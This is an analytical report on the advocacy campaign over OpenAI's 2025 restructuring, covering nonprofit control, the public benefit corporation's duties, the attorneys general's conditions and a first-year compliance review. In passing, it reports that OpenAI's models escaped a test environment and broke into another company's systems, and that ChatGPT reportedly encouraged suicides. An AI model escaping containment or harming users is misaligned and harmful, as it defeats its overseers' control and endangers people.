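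The signatories accepted that OpenAI's structure put it at a competitive disadvantage but said that OpenAI had chosen this deliberately. They said the competitive argument for restructuring assumed that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI before its rivals. They found this hard to believe given OpenAI's record, and thought the nonprofit's duty to humanity was the main thing that set OpenAI apart. If the concern was that China might build AGI first, they said, OpenAI could help another American company.

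Weiss had a good reply to part of this. He thought society benefits if OpenAI stays competitive and offers a different balance between capability and safety, even if another company reaches AGI first. A nonprofit in full control of a company that can't afford to build advanced AI would have little influence. But this argument justifies only the changes OpenAI needed to raise money, and the signatories doubted that ending nonprofit control was one of them.

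OpenAI's second argument was that investors wanted a simpler structure. Some investors had leverage. NBC DFW reported that OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it did not restructure by the end of 2025. But the signatories pointed out that when OpenAI described investors' demands, it referred to the "capital structure", and specifically to unfamiliar profit caps. OpenAI could change how it divided profits and still leave the nonprofit in charge.

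One of OpenAI's reasons did concern control. It said the board could not directly consider its funders' interests. The signatories replied that the board could already consider investors' interests when doing so advanced the charitable purpose, but could not put them ahead of that purpose. They thought OpenAI wanted to remove this limit. This is their most convincing answer. OpenAI's announcement on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control also suggests that the funding did not depend on ending that control, although Hedley thought the control on offer by then was much weaker.

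OpenAI's third argument was that the plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The signatories answered that the nonprofit was already rich on paper because it had a claim on the company's future profits. The plan would exchange that claim for shares, and OpenAI had not assigned a monetary value to the nonprofit's control. They also saw no reason for the nonprofit to give up control to do charitable work, since it could already make grants. It had made about $2.6 million in grants in its most recent reported year.

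Some critics thought a rich nonprofit could make things worse. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that it would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The company could point to the foundation's good works while deciding on prices and safety like any other business.

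*Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that when the letter became public, OpenAI mostly repeated its reply to the brief, including the remark about former employees at Anthropic. The organisers responded that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

### If the old structure had already failed

The signatories argued that OpenAI could not be trusted to win the race, and listed things it had done under nonprofit control. It had reportedly rushed safety tests to meet a release date. It had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the safety of very advanced AI, a promise they said it broke. It had publicly supported regulation while privately lobbying against it. They also listed the non-disparagement agreements that had led to the 2024 letter.

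The signatories anticipated the objection that this list shows nonprofit control doesn't work. They argued in a footnote that if OpenAI had broken its commitment to a charitable purpose, "the answer is to enforce it". Jason Green-Lowe, a signatory who ran the Center for AI Policy, told reporters that OpenAI would presumably behave worse without a nonprofit above it.

This reasoning is sound, since people don't usually repeal a law because someone has broken it, but it depends on somebody enforcing the rules. The attorneys general had the same powers throughout the period of these lapses, and the signatories cited no case in which either had used them against OpenAI. Weiss thought Altman and the investors would also have considerable control over OpenAI whatever its legal documents said, as the board found when it tried to fire Altman in 2023.

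The signatories seem to have agreed that the old structure needed repair, since they admitted that its safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them. They wanted the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring. They also wanted the board to have its own staff and budget, relevant expertise and regular information from the company, and they suggested that an independent body might oversee the changes. These requests are a better answer to the objection than the footnote is, because they address why a board with full legal power might fail to use it.

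### Bespoke governance in 2024 and 2025

Hilton and Kokotajlo signed *Not for Private Gain*, which defends the kind of bespoke corporate governance they had called insufficient in the 2024 letter.

Public enforcement helps reconcile the two positions. In 2024 the signatories objected to relying on companies to police themselves without effective government oversight. Nonprofit control went beyond self-policing because it allowed two elected attorneys general to take OpenAI's directors to court. Hilton made a similar point in a statement to NBC DFW, saying that during his time at OpenAI its leaders had described their duty to humanity as "a legally binding promise" enforced through the corporate structure. He could doubt that the board would resist investors on its own and still want the state to keep its power to intervene.

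That only partly removes the tension, because an attorney general is not an AI regulator. Charity law lets Bonta and Jennings ask whether OpenAI's directors are being faithful to their purpose, but it doesn't specify how much testing a model needs, and courts are reluctant to overrule directors on such questions. It also gives them no comparable power over AI developers that were never charities. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Delaware's attorney general complained that it was unfair to make a charity's beneficiaries depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". Walsh replied that the law still left the job to the attorney general.

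Enforcement also requires information, the subject of the 2024 letter. Jennings and Bonta can't act on a rushed safety test they never hear about, and the people most likely to know about one work at OpenAI.

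## The later letters and the terms on which OpenAI restructured

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the April letter became public, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit company would still become a PBC, and the nonprofit would own a large block of its shares. OpenAI would remove the profit cap, which Altman argued had suited a world with one dominant AGI project but not one with many strong AGI companies. OpenAI (2025) attributed its change of plan on nonprofit control to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general, and did not mention its former employees.

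Fortune (2025) described the announcement as OpenAI backing down. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Investors took the announcement calmly. SoftBank could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief saw little difference from the earlier plan and said "nothing has really changed", Obsolete reports. SoftBank may have cared most about the profit cap, which OpenAI meant to remove under both plans.

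### Electing directors and running the company

The organisers of the April letter wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May. Five people signed: Page Hedley; Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; Nathan Calvin of Encode; and Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on PBCs. None of them was a named signatory of the 2024 letter.

Not For Private Gain (2025) said the new plan might be "a step in the right direction", but argued that "control" now meant something different. Under the existing structure, the nonprofit managed the company through an entity it owned outright. A controlling shareholder in a public benefit corporation has much less power by default. It can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions such as a merger, but the directors run the business.

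The directors would also have different duties. Suppose a PBC director elected by the nonprofit must choose between an early launch and more testing. She has to weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, even though the nonprofit elected her, and she may decide to launch early. The nonprofit can remove her, but her successor will have the same duty and may reach the same decision.

That argument is a little too strong. Delaware law protects almost any informed and disinterested decision by a PBC's directors, so the nonprofit could pick directors who would be legally safe in strongly favoring the mission. But the attorneys general have authority only over the nonprofit's own directors, so they could not force the PBC's directors to favor the mission.

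The five therefore asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that put the mission and the Charter above every other interest. They also wanted the nonprofit to keep at least the powers it already had, including the power to fire directors and executives. Failing that, they wanted another enforcement system as independent as the attorneys general.

A spokesperson replied that the nonprofit would continue to control the PBC, "full stop", according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025). The five had already assumed that the nonprofit would control the PBC's board and were asking what else it would control.

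### OpenAI's letter to California

OpenAI's lawyers gave Bonta a fuller defence on 15 May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It answered the petition that the California nonprofits had sent him on 9 April and did not mention *Not for Private Gain*. The lawyers confirmed that the nonprofit could remove PBC directors "at any time, for any reason", and that the PBC would need its consent to change the mission or sell the company. They also agreed with the central legal point of the 12 May letter, acknowledging that PBC directors must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects.

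The lawyers used the former employees' brief as evidence for OpenAI. They described it as a filing in support of Musk, then quoted its statements that the 2019 structure was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent" and a "fundamental safeguard". This is fair evidence about the past, but the twelve former employees had praised a structure in which the nonprofit managed the company and profit came second to the mission. OpenAI was about to replace it with one in which directors would balance the two.

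The petitioners had suggested that the staff who demanded Altman's return in November 2023 were protecting their equity. In a footnote, the lawyers said there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". A former employee who had signed the staff's letter disagreed, telling Obsolete that employees were in the middle of a tender offer, a chance to sell their shares, and that people had millions of dollars at stake. The former employee also said many colleagues had feared the company would die. One anonymous account can't establish what hundreds of employees wanted, but it is some support for the petitioners' claim.

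OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many of the company's most powerful detractors, including Musk, stood to profit if it faltered and had "sponsored a false narrative". They also said that the petitioners' positions echoed those of competitors. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the California coalition, complained to Obsolete that OpenAI was now implying that his members worked with Musk. *Not for Private Gain*'s organisers told Obsolete that they had taken no money from OpenAI's competitors and that none of their signatories worked for one.

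The lawyers also accused the petitioners of a misconception for writing on 9 April that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its core work. This was OpenAI's announced plan when they wrote it.

### The August letter

By summer OpenAI had still published few details. On 4 August the organisers of *Not for Private Gain* joined the California coalition and The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, in an open letter to OpenAI itself. The more than 100 initial signatories included nine former OpenAI team members, among them Helen Toner, who was on the board that fired Altman. Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*, quotes their complaint that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom".

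This time the signatories asked for information. According to Encode, their seven questions covered:

1. OpenAI's legal duty to put its charitable mission first
2. whether the nonprofit would lose its power
3. possible financial conflicts of interest among the nonprofit's board members
4. the caps on investors' profits
5. whether OpenAI would commercialise AGI
6. its commitment to the Charter
7. the nonprofit's operating agreement with its for-profit subsidiary

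OpenAI does not appear to have published a direct reply. Its agreements with the attorneys general later answered some of the questions, including those about the mission, the Charter and the nonprofit's powers. They did not answer the question about conflicts of interest, which the campaign was still pressing in September 2026.

On 19 August a man came to the door of Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, with legal documents from OpenAI. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* presents this as OpenAI retaliating for the letter, which by then had more than 10,000 signatures. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it.

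### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. The conditions they set for the restructuring are nearly the same. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit.

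The most important condition, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. OpenAI had to write this rule into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The rule covers the case Hedley had worried about, in which investors want a launch before the safety tests are finished.

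The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. He may attend the PBC's board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

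OpenAI also agreed to publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission and to meet regularly with Bonta's office. It must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a weakening of its own special shares. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have a second director who was not on the PBC's board.

The limits of the safety rule are hard for outsiders to determine because part of the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published. Not for Private Gain also criticized the rule for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. In those decisions, the directors must still balance profit against the mission.

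### The six safeguards after October 2025

The organisers of *Not for Private Gain* had listed six safeguards in April. None survived entirely unchanged.

| Safeguard | Result | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Partly kept | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Partly kept | Covers the nonprofit's use of its remaining powers; the attorneys general can also enforce the agreements |
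| The nonprofit owns profits above the cap | Lost | The nonprofit has 26% of the shares and a right to more if their value rises tenfold |
| A majority of the board is independent | Kept | The PBC's board judges which of its members are independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost | The nonprofit can appoint directors and approve safety decisions |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Kept in the Charter | The commitment is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation |

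The Charter entry is weaker than it looks. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the PBC will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and California's agreement requires the PBC to publish them. Not for Private Gain thinks the stop-and-assist commitment would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate. OpenAI could therefore face a dispute with the attorneys general if it abandoned the Charter, but it is much less clear how they could make it stop competing with a rival.

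Investors gained most from the end of the profit cap. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Its previous direct stake was reportedly about 2%, but it was also entitled to all profits above the cap. The new terms are therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does well but its profits don't far exceed the old cap.

The public loses a great deal from the restructuring if OpenAI does extraordinarily well. Obsolete uses the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI to imagine an OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Most of that would have gone to the nonprofit under the old caps, while a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before counting any extra shares or dilution by new investors. The numbers are speculative, and the comparison depends on what the undisclosed caps had become by 2025.

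The nonprofit receives the extra shares only if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that this condition rewards speed and might influence the committee that decides whether a model is safe to release.

The nonprofit also lost its claim to AGI. Not for Private Gain says that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. Fortune (2025) reports a narrower limit, under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until someone verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first.

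### The critics' verdicts

In November 2025 Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin judged the restructuring "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. No named signatory of the 2024 letter joined them. They were most worried about the directors. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be overseeing themselves. Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

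Todor Markov, whose declaration had accompanied the former employees' brief, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He told Obsolete that the overlap between the two boards mattered less because the nonprofit's directors still owe a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. That is true, but an attorney general would have to show that a director had voted as a PBC director when he should have voted as a nonprofit one. This would be hard to show because the same person casts both votes and little of the reasoning is public.

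The day after the deal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence came out in May 2026, when Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's suit that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back.

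This is the best evidence that the nonprofit's power is real. It would be stronger if Kolter had said which models he meant, how long the delays lasted and what the committee had found. A company that agrees to a short delay might not agree to a long one that let a competitor overtake it.

### The first year

In September 2026, Whitmer, Dong, Calvin and two colleagues, Ben Rashkovich and Brian McGrail, reviewed OpenAI's compliance. Again, no named Right to Warn signatory took part, and Hedley was no longer listed. Not For Private Gain (2026) graded twenty commitments and found no definite breach. It rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", which often meant no public sign of a problem. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the safety rule itself, the resources OpenAI gives the nonprofit, and the independence of the PBC's board.

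There is fairly strong evidence that the nonprofit lacks the resources to oversee the PBC. The reviewers found no sign that it had any staff dedicated to this work, and it still had no chief executive. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, who have to supervise a company with thousands of employees. Taylor testified at the trial that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny the nonprofit's supervisory role, but it's a strange description from the chair of both boards, given that the nonprofit has the power to halt releases.

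Whether the board was independent depends on the definition of independence. Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI, so the board easily met a test based on employment. But the reviewers counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including several who ran companies that were OpenAI customers.

On the safety rule, the reviewers relied heavily on an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The reviewers could not tell whether the committee had known of earlier warning signs. Without that information, the incident is better evidence of poor safety practice than of directors putting profit first.

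Soon afterwards, on 9 September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the nonprofit's board alone. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, accepts that this met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline, but notes that the nonprofit's other nine directors still sit on both boards.

The first annual report on the mission was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it when the reviewers wrote in September, and it is unclear whether the company has done so since.

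### How much the letters changed

The attorneys general were at work before any of the 2025 letters. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the former employees filed their brief. Her office says she focused from the start on whether the mission would come first, whether the nonprofit would keep control and whether it would be treated fairly. The office attributes the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Elected officials are likely to overstate their own role in press releases, but OpenAI also credited both offices.

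OpenAI also acknowledged "civic leaders", which probably refers at least partly to the California coalition. OpenAI's lawyers used almost the same phrase for the petitioners in the 15 May letter. The former employees' brief appears most clearly in these exchanges where those lawyers used it themselves.

OpenAI had other reasons to change course. Four days before the announcement, the judge had let part of Musk's suit go ahead. In February, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly as a defence against Musk's takeover bid. *Not for Private Gain* cited that report. OpenAI was therefore discussing some version of nonprofit control over the PBC's board about two months before the brief and the April letter.

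The organisers more plausibly influenced the details. On 12 May they asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate that put the mission first. In October OpenAI adopted one, limited to safety and security. They had also warned in April that OpenAI might drop the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Jennings's outside counsel could have thought of both independently, but the letters had publicly described the problem and a workable remedy months before the attorneys general settled.

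Other terms appear to have come from the attorneys general themselves. OpenAI's promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers followed a letter they sent its board in September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. The commitment to keep its headquarters in California was unrelated to the campaign's requests.

The campaign had the least success with the requests that would have cost investors the most. The attorneys general did not preserve the profit cap or the nonprofit's claim to AGI, and they let the PBC's directors weigh profit against the mission on every issue except safety and security.
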